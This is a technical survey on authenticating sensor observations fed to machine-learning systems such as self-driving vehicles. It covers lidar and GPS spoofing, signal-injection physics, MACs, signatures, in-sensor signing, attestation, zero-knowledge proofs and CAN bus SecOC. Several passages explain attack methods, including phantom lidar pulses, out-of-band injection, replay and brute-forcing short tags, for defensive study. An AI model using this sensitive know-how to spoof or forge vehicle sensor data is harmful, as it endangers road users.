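# Authenticating Observations for Machine-Learning Systems and Weighting Them by Trust

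## Where an observation can be falsified, and what authentication means

A machine-learning system that drives a car or runs a factory acts on observations, which are numbers that a sensor, a radio or another computer delivers to it. Anyone who can forge those numbers can influence the system without breaking into it. Authenticating an observation means checking, usually with cryptography, that the data came from the source it names and that nobody altered it on the way. Weighting observations by trust means using the results of such checks, together with evidence about whether the data is plausible, to set how much each source influences the final decision. Authentication developed in computer security, and trust weighting developed in statistics and control engineering. Cryptography can establish where a reading came from, but a reading with a valid signature can still be false.

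A self-driving delivery vehicle in a city, for example, gets its position from a satellite navigation receiver and images from a camera. Its lidar measures distance with laser pulses to produce a cloud of three-dimensional points, and its radio receives messages from other vehicles, such as a notice that one of them is braking. The decision component, here a chain of neural networks and a planner, turns these inputs into steering and braking. The observation channel is the whole path from an event in the street, through a sensor and its links, to the decision component. In the standard design, the software runs perception first, then planning, then control. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey in security research), point out that each module relies on the previous module's output being correct.

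### One reading, from the street to the brakes

Suppose a van stands 30 metres ahead of an automated vehicle. The vehicle's lidar fires an infrared pulse, which reflects off the van and returns about 200 nanoseconds later. A photodetector turns the returning light into a current. A part that converts a physical quantity into an electrical one is called a transducer. A digitiser converts the current into numbers, and the sensor computes the distance as r = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the round-trip time. The sensor sends this point and many others over a cable to the vehicle's computer. Preprocessing software corrects the points for the vehicle's own movement, a neural network groups them into an object, and the planner slows the vehicle down.

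An attacker can falsify an observation by altering the physical scene, for example by placing a sheet of cardboard or a mirror in the street, or a sticker on a traffic sign. The hardware still works as designed. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, 2019) gives the example of an open flame held to a temperature sensor, which then measures the heat of the flame instead of the temperature of the room.

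A second way to falsify an observation is to inject a signal at the transducer. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) divides these attacks by the signal they use. An in-band attack uses the kind of signal that the sensor measures, so the output voltage is proportional to the sum s(t) + a(t) of the real signal and the attacker's. Against the lidar, the attacker fires a laser so that a pulse reaches the detector 100 nanoseconds after the outgoing one, and a phantom object appears at 15 metres. The false pulse must arrive before the true reflection. An out-of-band attack uses a signal that the sensor should not respond to, such as sound at the resonant frequency of a gyroscope, infrared light in a camera meant for visible light, or radio waves that a circuit board's traces pick up like an antenna. According to *Sensor Security* (2022), such attacks work because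 the transducer responds to a fake input just as it does to a legitimate one, and the electronics behind it accept whatever comes out. Spoofing means feeding a sensor or receiver a false signal that it accepts as real.

The digitiser can make things worse. One would expect it to smooth away a fast radio signal, because its sampling stage acts as a low-pass filter. But its amplifiers and protective diodes do not respond in exact proportion to their input. Their output contains a term a₂v² beside the proportional term a₁v. For an injected wave v = A sin ωt, the squared term is

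a₂A² sin² ωt = (a₂A²/2)(1 − cos 2ωt).

The filter removes the fast cosine and leaves the constant a₂A²/2, which looks like a shift in the measured quantity. The attacker can make this shift follow a chosen curve by slowly varying the amplitude A. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen conclude that there is no way to authenticate the measurement itself or the analogue part of the connection. Acoustic attacks have worked even on gyroscopes and accelerometers that combine the sensor, digitiser and processor on one chip with a protected digital output.

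Someone with a screwdriver and a few minutes can also replace the lidar with a device that outputs whatever they like, or turn the camera to face a wall.

The attacker can change, delay, delete, insert or replay data on the cable or the radio link. Replaying means recording genuine data and presenting it again later or elsewhere. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen mention forged tyre-pressure transmissions that set off a car's warning lights, but they leave such cases out of their survey because cryptography easily protects digital interfaces. Cryptography on the link does not protect the vehicle's computer, where an intruder who controls the software can rewrite the points after they have passed every check, replace the neural network, or send the brake command directly.

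### Four properties of a reading

Everyday talk of "trusted data" runs together several properties that can come apart:

- Authenticity: the data came from the source it claims.
- Integrity: nobody has altered the data since it left its source.
- Freshness: the data is recent, and is not a recording played back.
- Truthfulness: the reading matches the state of the world it is taken to describe.

Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, limits data integrity to the constancy of data values and excludes the information that the values represent. The glossary has a term close to truthfulness, "correctness integrity", but describes it as "neither well-known nor precisely defined". Freshness is a separate property because, as Shirey notes, data with an authenticated origin may date from any time in the past.

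An observation can be authentic, intact and fresh but still false, as in each of these three cases. An attacker's laser can make a lidar register a phantom point 15 metres ahead, which the lidar then signs with its own genuine key. A satellite receiver can lock on to a forged signal and compute a position two streets away, and that wrong position may reach the computer unchanged. A vehicle whose owner has modified its software can send a correctly signed message, a twentieth of a second old, saying that it is braking hard when it is cruising at constant speed.

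Wu, Pereira and colleagues (2017), in *New Directions*, make the same complaint about authentication methods that engineers borrowed from user logins. Once a device has logged in, the system treats everything it sends as legitimate, even if somebody has moved the device or tampered with it. Conversely, an unsigned message from an older vehicle may be accurate, so a system that discards everything it cannot verify loses some true information.

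### Keys, tags and certificates

A key is a number that controls a cryptographic computation, which only someone who has the key can feasibly perform. A hash function needs no key. It maps data of any length to a short value of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given value, or two inputs that produce the same value. A hash can reveal accidental damage, but it does not stop an attacker, who can alter the data and compute a new hash. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises in its guideline on cryptographic mechanisms against relying on a hash alone where that could happen.

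A message authentication code, or MAC, lets the vehicle's computer detect lidar data that was altered on the way. The lidar and the computer share a secret key K. For each message m, the lidar computes a short tag t = MAC(K, m) and sends both m and t. The computer recomputes the tag from m and its own copy of K, then checks that it matches t. Someone who alters m on the cable cannot produce the matching tag without K. MACs suit a sensor that sends data continuously because they are fast to compute, using the same simple operations as hashing or ordinary encryption.

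The drawback of a MAC is that the sender and verifier share a secret key, so anyone who can check a tag can also make one. If ten devices hold the same key, an intruder in one of them can impersonate the other nine. Giving each pair of devices its own key prevents this, but a thousand vehicles that all talk to one another would then need 499,500 keys, and each vehicle would have to agree on a secret with every unfamiliar vehicle before it could authenticate that vehicle's braking reports.

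A digital signature uses a pair of keys, one private and one public. The sender hashes the message and computes the signature from the hash with the private key, which never leaves the device. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot use that key to forge one. A thousand vehicles need a thousand key pairs. A signature can also convince a third party, such as an accident investigator, of who sent a message, whereas a MAC could have come from either holder of the shared key. Signing and checking are slow because they involve arithmetic on very large numbers or on elliptic curves, and NIST describes public-key algorithms as much slower than those with a shared key.

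A certificate shows whose public key a vehicle is using. It is a small file that names an entity, contains its public key, and carries the signature of a trusted party, the certification authority. The delivery vehicle stores the authority's public key, so it can check the certificate of a car it has never encountered and then use the key in that certificate to check the car's message. If a thief extracts a car's private key, the authority adds the car's certificate to a list of revoked ones, but the delivery vehicle will accept the thief's messages until it receives the updated list.

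None of these tags shows that data is fresh, because a recorded message still has a valid tag when it is resent. The sender therefore includes a counter or time stamp in the data before computing the tag, or the receiver sends a random number and requires a reply that contains it.

Attestation uses signatures to provide evidence of which hardware and software produced the data. At start-up, a protected part of the chip hashes the software that is about to run. When a verifier sends a random number, the chip signs that number together with the hash, and the verifier compares the hash with a list of approved versions. This kind of attestation would not reveal an intruder who exploits a flaw in approved software while it runs.

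All of these tools compute on bits, so they can protect a reading only after it has been digitised. They cannot protect against falsification that happens earlier, in the street, the transducer or the analogue wiring.

### How a false reading becomes an action

A false sensor reading does not necessarily affect the vehicle's behaviour. In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) selected 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences for self-driving cars, ground robots and drones. They drew graphs that trace how a physical attack can cause errors in successive software modules and lead to a physical consequence such as a collision. Each link has a condition, and much depends on the error's precision (how exactly the attacker controls it) and continuity (how reliably it persists from one sensor frame to the next).

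Their worked example is a phantom vehicle that an attacker injects into lidar data to make the victim brake. Placing the phantom right in front of the victim, within about five metres, remains difficult against a modern lidar with a robust detector, because a nearby object returns a dense pattern of points. Injecting a moving phantom at medium range over many frames looks more feasible. The tracking module joins the detections into a path, the prediction module extends that path until it crosses the victim's own, and the planner brakes to avoid the predicted collision.

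Tracking and prediction can thus enlarge a modest error or suppress it. Many vehicles use a Kalman filter, which blends each new reading with a prediction from earlier ones and tends to remove an error that lasts a single frame. In an experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, sustaining a prediction error for six frames was substantially harder than causing it once. The effect of an error also depends on the driving software. One published attack relies on small errors about a parked car growing into large errors in its predicted motion, but Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, would not predict the motion of a stationary car.

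Fusion, the combining of several sources into one estimate, is a bigger obstacle to an attacker. If an attacker erases an object from the lidar data, the camera may still show it. Yet of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation that the survey tabulates, researchers had tested only 4 against fused sensors. The success rates of the rest are therefore little evidence of how those attacks would work on a vehicle that has both a camera and a lidar. Khan and colleagues, who reviewed 48 studies, stress that the rule for reconciling sensors is itself a target, and they simulated a combined attack with an infrared laser and lidar spoofing to illustrate this. The two positions are compatible because fusion defeats an attack on one sensor unless that sensor dominates the combined estimate. An attacker who understands the rule will aim for that case or attack two sensors at once.

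Zhang and colleagues also tried three overlooked attacks on recorded driving data, using published programs for detection, tracking and prediction:

- They switched the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker dropped the car's history and started a new track, too short for the predictor to use, so the real car no longer had a predicted path.
- They delayed the lidar stream by one second relative to the camera. The fused detector then missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. Nothing in the delayed data was forged, which shows why freshness matters even when origin and integrity are beyond doubt.
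- They shifted the vehicle's estimate of its own position by less than a metre. In one case the predictor then forecast that another car would accelerate towards it, although detection and tracking had worked correctly.

The survey presents these as demonstrations of concept, without tests on a moving vehicle. Its graphs are qualitative and drawn by hand, so they show which routes exist but not how probable they are. Fifteen specialists each checked a graph of a paper they had written or knew well. At least 90 per cent rated the graphs correct or largely correct on every count, but only 53 per cent were satisfied with the treatment of uncertainty. The survey also leaves out vehicles in which a single neural network does everything, and it leaves out attacks over the network, so it does not cover the delivery vehicle's radio messages.

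Defending the observation channel involves three tasks. The first is to establish origin, using tags, certificates and attestation to find out which device produced a reading and whether it arrived intact and on time. The second is to test content by looking for evidence that the reading is true, which cryptographic keys cannot provide. For instance, a system can probe a sensor with a secret physical signal, or compare its readings with other sensors and with the way vehicles can move. The third is to set influence by turning both results into a rule for action: a weight for each source, a gate that rejects some readings outright, or a fallback to a simpler, verified controller when the main one cannot be relied on. This rule is needed when, for example, the lidar reports a van at 15 metres under a valid tag but the camera shows an empty road, and the vehicle still has to decide how hard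 to brake.

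## Signing data inside the sensor

A sensor that holds its own key can sign a reading as soon as the reading is digitised, which is the earliest point at which cryptography can protect it. Research on such sensors grew out of arms control, where the equipment stood on the territory of the government being monitored.

### A seismometer on foreign soil

In the late 1970s, during negotiations on further limits to underground nuclear tests, Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, built the National Seismic Station. It was an unattended observatory for monitoring tests from inside the country that might carry them out. The host country controls the land around such a station and the line that carries its data out, so it could replace the record of an explosion with that of a quiet day. Encryption alone is not enough, because the host will suspect the station of spying if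 it cannot read the output. The host must therefore be able to read the data without being able to forge it.

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, spent years on this problem. His paper *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (1985) reviews an arrangement in which the sender adds an agreed pattern to each message, for example sixteen zeros after 48 bits of data, and encrypts all 64 bits together. The monitoring country accepts a message only if the decrypted version ends in sixteen zeros. A forger without the key has to guess, and about one guess in 65,536 succeeds.

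If the station and the monitor share a single key, the host can have that key only after each message has gone out, because having it earlier would let the host forge messages. Until then, the host has to trust that the message contains nothing extra. A pair of keys removes this delay. The station encrypts with a secret key, and the host holds the matching decryption key from the start, so it can read every message before forwarding it but cannot forge one. This is essentially the digital signature described in the previous section.

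Simmons then found a way for the station to cheat. El Gamal's signature scheme, new at the time, uses a public prime p, a public number w, a secret key u and a public key k = wᵘ mod p. To sign a message m, the sender picks a fresh random number r, computes x = wʳ mod p, and solves

m = ux + ry (mod p − 1)

for y. The signature is the pair (x, y), and anyone can check that kˣxʸ equals wᵐ modulo p. The sender can put a hidden message in the place of r. A receiver who knows u recovers it as r = (m − ux)/y modulo p − 1, while the host sees only a valid signature on an honest reading. In this scheme the hidden message can be as long as the open one. The trick has a price, because the receiver now holds the signing key and could forge readings too.

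By 1988 Simmons considered the whole problem solved. His paper *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* chains two or more authentication channels together, so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. The parties can forge data undetectably only if all of them collude, and an outside arbiter can check the result. The solution assumes that any deception is in the data itself, through forgery, modification or retransmission, so it does not cover interference with the ground or the seismometer. When a comprehensive test ban was taking shape in the 1990s, Draelos recommended public-key authentication at all critical stations in *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, because many countries would need to check the same data.

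### Signing on the host or in the sensor

The person holding a phone may want to fake its sensor readings. Stefan Saroiu and Alec Wolman of Microsoft Research worked on two remedies, which differ in where the signature is made. In 2010 they proposed giving each sensor in a phone the functions of a trusted platform module (TPM), a small chip that stores keys and signs on a computer's behalf. Haider and Rinner (2018), in *Trustworthy and Privacy-Aware Sensing for Internet of Things*, note that this was a conceptual design without a prototype.

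The other remedy leaves the sensor unchanged and signs its readings on the host (the phone or laptop that reads the sensor). In *Software Abstractions for Trusted Sensors* (2012), Liu, Saroiu and colleagues built this version for a GPS receiver. A small program, isolated from the operating system, takes sole control of the receiver and signs each reading with a key that the trusted hardware protects. The same key signs an attestation of the isolated program. The recipient checks the signature and then the attestation to learn which software configuration produced the reading. Malware in the ordinary operating system can destroy a signed reading but cannot alter it without being detected.

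Host signing on a laptop requires trusting the isolated sensor software and the hypervisor, the program that isolates it. On a phone with an ARM processor, it requires trusting everything that runs in the processor's protected mode. Liu and colleagues give no guarantees if an attacker breaks any of this, or if someone physically tampers with the hardware. The cable between the sensor and the host is also exposed, because the host signs whatever data it receives, even if the data was altered on the way.

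When a sensor signs its own data, this list no longer includes the host's software or the cable, only the sensor chip, its firmware and the manufacturer that certified its key. An intruder who took over the delivery vehicle's main computer could no longer forge lidar frames that a remote party would accept as coming from the lidar, but could still send false commands to the brakes.

Liu and colleagues also found that a signature on the reading alone can be misleading. Some positioning receivers have a test mode that reports simulated locations, and a signed simulated location looks exactly like a signed real one. The researchers' interface therefore signs the sensor's settings together with the reading. For a camera, these are the flash mode, exposure, resolution and every other setting that affects the picture.

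### Deriving the key from the chip

Early attempts to attach security chips to sensors were slow. Haider and Rinner cite a 2009 prototype, a TPM wired to a Nokia phone, which took 1.92 seconds to attest a reading. A later camera with a TPM built into its sensing unit ran at only 9 frames per second at 320 by 240 pixels. A TPM also adds cost and does not resist physical attack.

Haider and Rinner instead derived the key from the chip itself, using a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose output depends on tiny manufacturing differences that nobody can deliberately reproduce. Their PUF had 1,040 ring oscillators, which are small loops of logic gates that switch on and off at slightly different speeds in each copy. The chip ran the oscillators in pairs, with each oscillator driving a counter. When one counter overflowed, the chip read three bits from the middle of the other. Together,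 the pairs gave 3,117 bits.

A key has to be identical every time, but an average of 3.6 per cent of these bits changed between 0 and 60 °C, and 6.97 per cent changed in the worst case. The chip therefore stores 1,381 bits of helper data for an error-correcting code, which rebuilds the same 160-bit key at each start-up in under 100 milliseconds and fails at most once in a million attempts. The bits from ten different boards differed from one another in 51.1 per cent of positions, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. The key exists in readable form only while the chip has power.

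They then built a camera node that used this key and measured the security overhead at 640 by 480 pixels. Encrypting a frame took 3.4 milliseconds, hashing it took 2.5, and signing each clip took 6.3. The whole application, including event detection, needed 27 milliseconds per frame, which allows 37 frames per second. The image sensor delivered only 30, so the security operations did not limit the frame rate. Each clip grew by 416 bits, with 256 for a time stamp and 160 for the signature.

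These 2018 figures come from an unoptimised prototype with a 666 MHz chip and shorter keys than those in current products, and they do not carry over directly to a vehicle. Hashing time grows with the amount of data, so an 8-megapixel frame would take about 65 milliseconds to hash on the same chip, about twice the interval between frames at 30 per second. A dedicated hashing circuit would be the obvious remedy. The prototype's image sensor and signing chip were also separate parts on neighbouring boards, so the pixels travelled between them unsigned.

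### How Apple Reference Image works

In September 2026, Apple announced Apple Reference Image, an optional mode for the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max that signs data inside the image sensor (Apple, 2026). It is meant to show that a picture is a photograph taken by a real sensor within a known period. The description of the protocol below follows *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026), which relies largely on Apple's own documents.

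1. During manufacture the image sensor generates a key pair for ECDSA, a widely used signature algorithm. According to Apple, the private key never leaves the sensor. Apple reads out the public key and certifies it. The phone's security processor, the Secure Enclave, creates a separate key, and a signed file called the device manifest ties the two identities together.
2. In daily use the phone regularly asks Apple's time service for a signed time token, on average every 15 minutes, and keeps the latest one.
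3. When the photographer uses the mode, the sensor restarts through a secure boot into a special capture mode. In this mode the sensor's own firmware cannot modify the pixels.
4. The sensor signs the pixels and its own metadata immediately after capture, before the operating system receives them.
5. The Secure Enclave adds a second signature. It covers a hash of the sensor's signature and the few values that originate outside the sensor, such as the focal length and the limits of the digital zoom.
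6. The phone requests a second time token after the capture.
7. The phone encrypts the whole package, which Apple calls a secure digital negative, and sends it to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system of attested servers. A server checks the signatures, the time tokens and the pairing of sensor and phone, and calculates a score for its confidence in the sensor. It turns the raw pixels into a JPEG, consults the revocation records and obtains a final signature on the result.

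With R for the raw pixels, h for a digest of the time and manifest data, M for the outside metadata and H for a hash function, Husain and Nguyen write the two capture signatures as

σ_S = Sign(sensor key, R ∥ h) and σ_E = Sign(Enclave key, H(σ_S) ∥ M),

where ∥ means that one item follows the other. Because σ_E includes a hash of σ_S, nobody can take the focal length and zoom data from one photograph and attach it to another.

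The first time token sets the earliest time the sensor could have signed the package, because the package contains the token and the token did not exist before then. The second sets the latest time the capture could have been made, because the time service signs a digest of it. Apple considers these tokens much stronger than a time stamp from the phone's operating system, whose clock the owner can set.

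Apple's design prevents two attacks. Malware in the operating system cannot change the pixels before the sensor signs them, and someone who feeds false pixels into the connection behind the sensor has no key to sign them with. Host signing in isolated software prevents only the malware attack. Apple's design does not check what is in front of the lens, so a photograph of a screen would still carry valid signatures.

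### The contrast with C2PA

Most of the camera industry's work on provenance follows C2PA, a standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. As Apple describes it, software attaches provenance metadata to the image after capture and certifies the history of later edits. If a newspaper crops and brightens a photograph, each edit adds to a record that readers can inspect.

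Apple objects that a compromise at any point in the editing chain undermines this record and that viewers cannot detect it. It also argues that systems that sign only at the end of the camera's processing will sign anything malware has inserted by then. It warns that a record tied to an identifiable device or person can endanger photographers in hostile places. Apple promises that an outside observer of two reference images cannot tell whether they came from the same phone.

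Apple is criticising an approach that competes with its own product, but its technical point about late signing is sound, and Liu and colleagues had designed their system against the same weakness fourteen years earlier. An edit history still has the advantage that it can record later edits, such as a crop. Apple's final signature covers a hash of the JPEG, so if a newspaper crops the picture, the file no longer matches the signature.

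### Who vouches for the processing

Like cropping, ordinary image processing changes the data and so invalidates the sensor's signature. Each pixel of a raw image records only one colour, so software has to fill in the other two (demosaicing), then correct for the lens, adjust the brightness and compress the result. A neural network usually receives an image that has gone through these steps and has also been resized. The decision component therefore has to verify that the image it receives was produced from the signed pixels using only permitted steps.

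One answer is trusted hardware on the device. In Liu and colleagues' scheme, isolated code checks the sensor's signature, processes the reading and passes on the result, while the hardware prevents other software from altering that code. This suits a vehicle because the computer that uses the result can also do the processing. But a flaw in the isolated code would affect every picture it processes.

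Apple does this work on its servers so that a phone hacked by its owner cannot interfere. The phone verifies a server's attestation before sending anything and checks that the server's software appears in a public, append-only log. Apple publishes these software images for inspection. Husain and Nguyen tested the limits of such checks by building a small imitation of the system with two approved programs, an ordinary one and one that secretly kept information for machine learning. Both programs passed every check and returned identical JPEGs for all 27 photographs tested. The researchers could reconstruct the second program's 64 by 64 pixel input almost exactly from the roughly 48 kilobytes it had kept.

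The experiment used none of Apple's servers, and Husain and Nguyen do not claim that Apple trains on these photographs. The outcome was also nearly certain from the start, since the researchers had put both programs on the approved list themselves. But it illustrates a limit of all attestation, which identifies a program but does not establish how that program behaves. Husain and Nguyen were concerned with privacy, but the same limit applies to accuracy. An approved program with a fault that erased small objects would also pass the checks, so someone has to read the code. They cite an analysis by Dittmar and colleagues, who could not match the published source for Apple's cloud system to the shipped programs by rebuilding them.

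A zero-knowledge proof would in principle remove the need to trust whoever runs the program. It is a short piece of data showing that a computation satisfies a stated rule, and anyone can check it without repeating the computation or seeing the inputs. *Hermes' Seal* (Hasan, Vassilev and colleagues, 2026) applied this to messages between vehicles. In the first test, a car detects a stop sign and proves to the cars behind that it is keeping a safe distance. An authority such as a road safety regulator first writes the rule as a set of equations over whole numbers, so a detection probability of 0.75 becomes 75. It then uses the equations to generate one key for making proofs and another for checking them.

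The safe distance is the reaction distance plus the braking distance,

d = vt + v²/(2μg),

where v is the speed, t the reaction time, μ the friction of the road and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 13.41 metres per second (30 miles per hour), with a reaction time of one second and a friction of 0.75, it comes to 25.6 metres. A computer with a consumer graphics card produced the proof in 8 milliseconds and checked it in 1. Without the graphics card, optimised software took 18 and 3 milliseconds.

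This speed is possible because the proof covers only numbers that the perception software outputs. It does not show that a neural network computed them from a real image. Hasan and colleagues rule out proving the whole network in real time and cite earlier systems to explain why. The table compares the performance figures they report for their own system with those for zkCNN, ZKML, vCNN and Mystique, four systems for proving neural-network computations.

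| What the proof covers | Time to prove | Time to check | Data to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-sign rule (Hasan and colleagues) | 8 ms | 1 ms | about 128 bytes |
| Accuracy of detections on five test images (Hasan and colleagues) | 87 ms | 20 ms | about 128 bytes |
| Image classifier VGG16 (zkCNN) | 20–30 s | not given | 200–300 kilobytes |
| Neural-network inference (ZKML) | 52.9 s | not given | 12 kilobytes |
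| Convolutional networks (vCNN) | up to 8 hours | 19 s | not given |
| Image classifier ResNet50 (Mystique) | not given | not given | over 1.5 gigabytes |

Even the stop-sign proof establishes less than it appears to. In the equations Hasan and colleagues print, the required distance and the actual distance are both public inputs, and nothing links the required distance to the car's hidden speed, so a dishonest car could supply two numbers that satisfy the rule. The rule also returns "safe" when the car reports a low probability that it has seen the sign. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge the general problem. They assume that the private inputs match what the sensor reported, and they leave proving that the model ran on genuine sensor data to future work with trusted hardware. Their proof system also needs a trusted party, because the authority must destroy the secret numbers it used to make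 the keys.

Of these methods, only trusted hardware is plausibly fast enough to authenticate images from the vehicle's own camera as it drives. Apple's method requires uploading every raw image, and a proof of the full processing takes seconds at best. A proof about a few output numbers is fast enough for radio messages, but the receiver needs some other reason to believe the numbers.

### Issuing, losing and revoking keys

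A signature can be trusted only if its key stays secret. Simmons's *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* describes how the US military protected shared secrets used to authenticate messages. The sender and receiver held matching sealed packets, each containing a random code and designed to show whether it had been opened. Anyone who obtained a code could authenticate a false message, so two people had to guard the packets together at nearly every stage. This procedure would be impractical for millions of cameras.

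Public-key systems shift the work to the factory. The maker of a TPM injects a key pair into each chip and signs a certificate for it, so the private key exists briefly outside the chip. Apple's sensor avoids this by generating its own key. In Haider and Rinner's design, an authority ties the key to the chip's irregularities and issues the certificate, then stays offline. All of these arrangements depend on the secrecy of the key that signs the certificates, because a thief who had it could create any number of imaginary sensors with valid certificates.

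An attacker who has the device can try to extract its individual key. Haider and Rinner expect tampering with their chip to change its irregularities and ruin the key, but the measurements they report cover temperature and differences between boards, not tampering. They also acknowledge that the chip's power consumption and radio emissions can reveal part of the key each time the chip rebuilds it at start-up. Designers can mask the intermediate values with random numbers or use circuits that draw the same power whatever the data.

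A thief who extracts a signing key can sign anything with it, and the only remedy is revocation. Apple's servers check the revocation records before issuing the final signature, so they approve no more images from a blocked sensor. Apple says it can also revoke fraudulent images later without revealing who took them. Both measures depend on somebody noticing the fraud. If investigators can establish when the thief extracted the key, time bounds can keep genuine images from before that date valid.

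The delivery vehicle's computer receives data from the same lidar for years, so it can store that lidar's public key at assembly and identify it without a certificate. Replacing the lidar is harder to secure, because the garage has to enrol a new key and anyone who can impersonate the garage can enrol a false sensor. Messages from unfamiliar vehicles still need certificates and revocation lists.

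Signature algorithms can also fail. In 1984 Simmons presented a second hidden channel, based on a signature scheme faster than El Gamal's, and John Pollard broke that scheme in the week after the conference. A sensor's signature algorithm may need to stay secure for as long as the device is in use, which for a vehicle may be fifteen years. Apple's final signature includes an algorithm intended to withstand quantum computers, but the key in the sensor is of an older type without that protection and will stay there for the life of the phone.

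### From photographs to control

Apple Reference Image and C2PA serve people who must decide whether a pictured event happened. Haider and Rinner's camera sends footage of a private home to a caretaker. Liu and colleagues' software acts on a signed reading without human judgement, but it follows a programmer's fixed rule that a storage drive can be unlocked only while the laptop is inside a permitted area. None of these systems supplies signed readings to a learned policy. Hermes' Seal comes closest, because a vehicle adds the reported object to its route planning if it accepts the proof and discards the message otherwise. Hasan and colleagues timed the proofs but did not test how a planner behaved with them.

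Time bounds several minutes apart are good enough for dating a news photograph, but a vehicle's control system needs much tighter ones because a one-second lidar delay can hide a car. The signature on each frame would have to cover a counter or a recent random number from the vehicle's computer, and the sensor would have to compute dozens of signatures a second. Because the lidar and the computer belong to the same vehicle and outsiders seldom need to verify the data, message authentication codes would usually be enough.

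## Protecting readings on the wires between sensor and computer

The difficulty with message authentication codes (MACs) inside a vehicle is fitting the tags into the link and computing them fast enough. In the delivery vehicle, a wheel-speed sensor sends a few bytes perhaps a hundred times a second, over a network whose frames have hardly any room for a tag. The camera sends a few megabytes thirty times a second, and full protection requires a computation over every byte.

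### A message on the CAN bus

Wheel speeds and similar small readings usually travel on a Controller Area Network, or CAN bus, a pair of wires with a protocol that Bosch introduced in the 1980s. The bus connects the vehicle's electronic control units, small computers for the brakes, engine, dashboard and other parts. A modern car has from a few tens to more than a hundred of these units, and a frame, or message, from one unit reaches all the others on its bus. Nothing in a plain CAN frame authenticates the sender. Cena, Seno and Scanzio (2025), in *Robust Multicast Origin Authentication in MACsec and CANsec for Automotive Scenarios*, describe thieves who connect a device to the bus, unlock the doors and start the engine. Attackers do not always need physical access. Bella, Biondi and colleagues (2021), in *CINNAMON*, note that hackers took remote control of a Jeep Cherokee in 2015 through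 its internet-connected entertainment system.

AUTOSAR, a partnership of vehicle makers and suppliers that publishes software standards, designed Secure Onboard Communication (SecOC) to authenticate such messages. Under AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication Protocol* (2024), the sender does the following:

1. It joins a 16-bit identifier for the type of message, the payload m and the full value of a counter c.
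2. It computes MAC(K, identifier ∥ m ∥ c) with the shared key K.
3. It keeps only the first bits of the result, for example 24 out of 128.
4. It sends the payload, usually the lowest few bits of the counter, and the shortened tag. Then it adds one to the counter.

The receiver has to rebuild the full counter before it can check the tag. Suppose the last message it accepted had counter 1,023, and a new message arrives with 2 in its eight counter bits. The next counter after 1,023 that ends in those eight bits is 1,026, so the receiver uses that value and treats two messages as missed. It computes the MAC with 1,026 and compares the first 24 bits with the tag it received. If an attacker replays an old message with counter 770, which ends in the same eight bits, the receiver again uses 1,026. The old tag was computed with 770, so it almost certainly does not match.

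When a check fails, the receiver may have missed more messages than the short counter can show. SecOC lets the receiver try the next possible value, here 1,282, and a few more before it discards the message. A control unit that has fallen too far behind needs a separate synchronisation message. *Extending AUTOSAR's Counter-based Solution for Freshness of Authenticated Messages in Vehicles* finds flaws in one of AUTOSAR's counter methods and proposes a way to resynchronise faster.

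A counter shows the order of messages but not their age. If a device on the link delayed every message by one second, the counter would still rise by one with each message and every tag would match. On a simple bus, no unit can hold frames back, because every unit receives them directly from the sender, but someone with access to the vehicle could cut the wires and insert a device that delays them. SecOC also allows a time stamp in place of the counter, which lets the receiver detect the delay as long as its clock and the sender's stay synchronized.

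### How hard a short tag is to guess

A classic CAN frame carries 64 bits of data, so a 24-bit tag leaves 40 bits for the reading and whatever part of the counter the sender transmits. AUTOSAR defines three standard profiles. The table's last column assumes that an attacker sends 1,000 random guesses a second and that the receiver tries one counter value for each.

| Profile | Tag | Counter bits sent | Bits left for data | Average time to a successful guess |
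|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 bits | 8 | 32 | 4.7 hours |
| 2 | 24 bits | 0 | 40 | 4.7 hours |
| 3 | 28 bits | 4 | 32 | 3.1 days |

A random guess at a 24-bit tag has a 1 in 2²⁴ chance of being right, or about 1 in 16.8 million. An attacker who makes 1,000 guesses a second needs about 4.7 hours on average to succeed, and has an even chance of success after about 3.2 hours. If the receiver tests four counter values before it discards a message, each false tag has four chances to match, and the average time falls to about 1.2 hours.

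A successful guess gets one false message accepted and does not reveal the key. Each wrong guess causes a failed check, which the receiver can count. If the receiver stopped accepting that type of message after 100 failures, the attacker would have about one chance in 168,000 of getting a false message accepted. But the attacker could then block a genuine sensor's messages by sending 100 bad frames, so the response to failed checks needs to be designed separately.

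AUTOSAR cites NIST guidance that tags of 64 bits or more protect sufficiently against guessing. Guessing a 64-bit tag at the same rate would take about 585 million years, but the tag would fill the whole frame. SecOC can send the tag in a second frame. Bella, Biondi and colleagues (2021) caution in *TOUCAN* that the extra traffic could delay urgent messages, and they keep everything in one frame with a 24-bit tag. Newer networks such as automotive Ethernet and CAN XL, the third generation of CAN, have room for longer tags.

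Computing the tags takes little processor time. On a microcontroller running at 84 MHz, Bella and colleagues computed a tag for a 64-bit message with Chaskey, a MAC designed for small processors, in 11.9 microseconds, or about 1,000 clock cycles. At that speed, a thousand messages a second would take up just over 1 per cent of the processor's time. However, their protocol follows Profile 2, which has no counter, so a recorded frame would pass the check if an attacker replayed it. AUTOSAR restricts that profile to systems without a synchronised counter.

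The specification also lets a manufacturer switch on an override that accepts messages even when they fail the check. This may be useful during development, but in a vehicle on the road it would make the tags pointless. It is therefore more informative to know how a manufacturer configured SecOC than to know only that a vehicle has it.

### Which member of the group sent it

*CINNAMON*'s threat model excludes attackers with privileged access to a control unit, and SecOC prevents the remaining attackers from forging, tampering with or replaying messages. An intruder who controls a unit can use its keys. In AUTOSAR's basic scheme, the sender and all its receivers share the same key, so a valid tag shows only that some member of the group sent the message.

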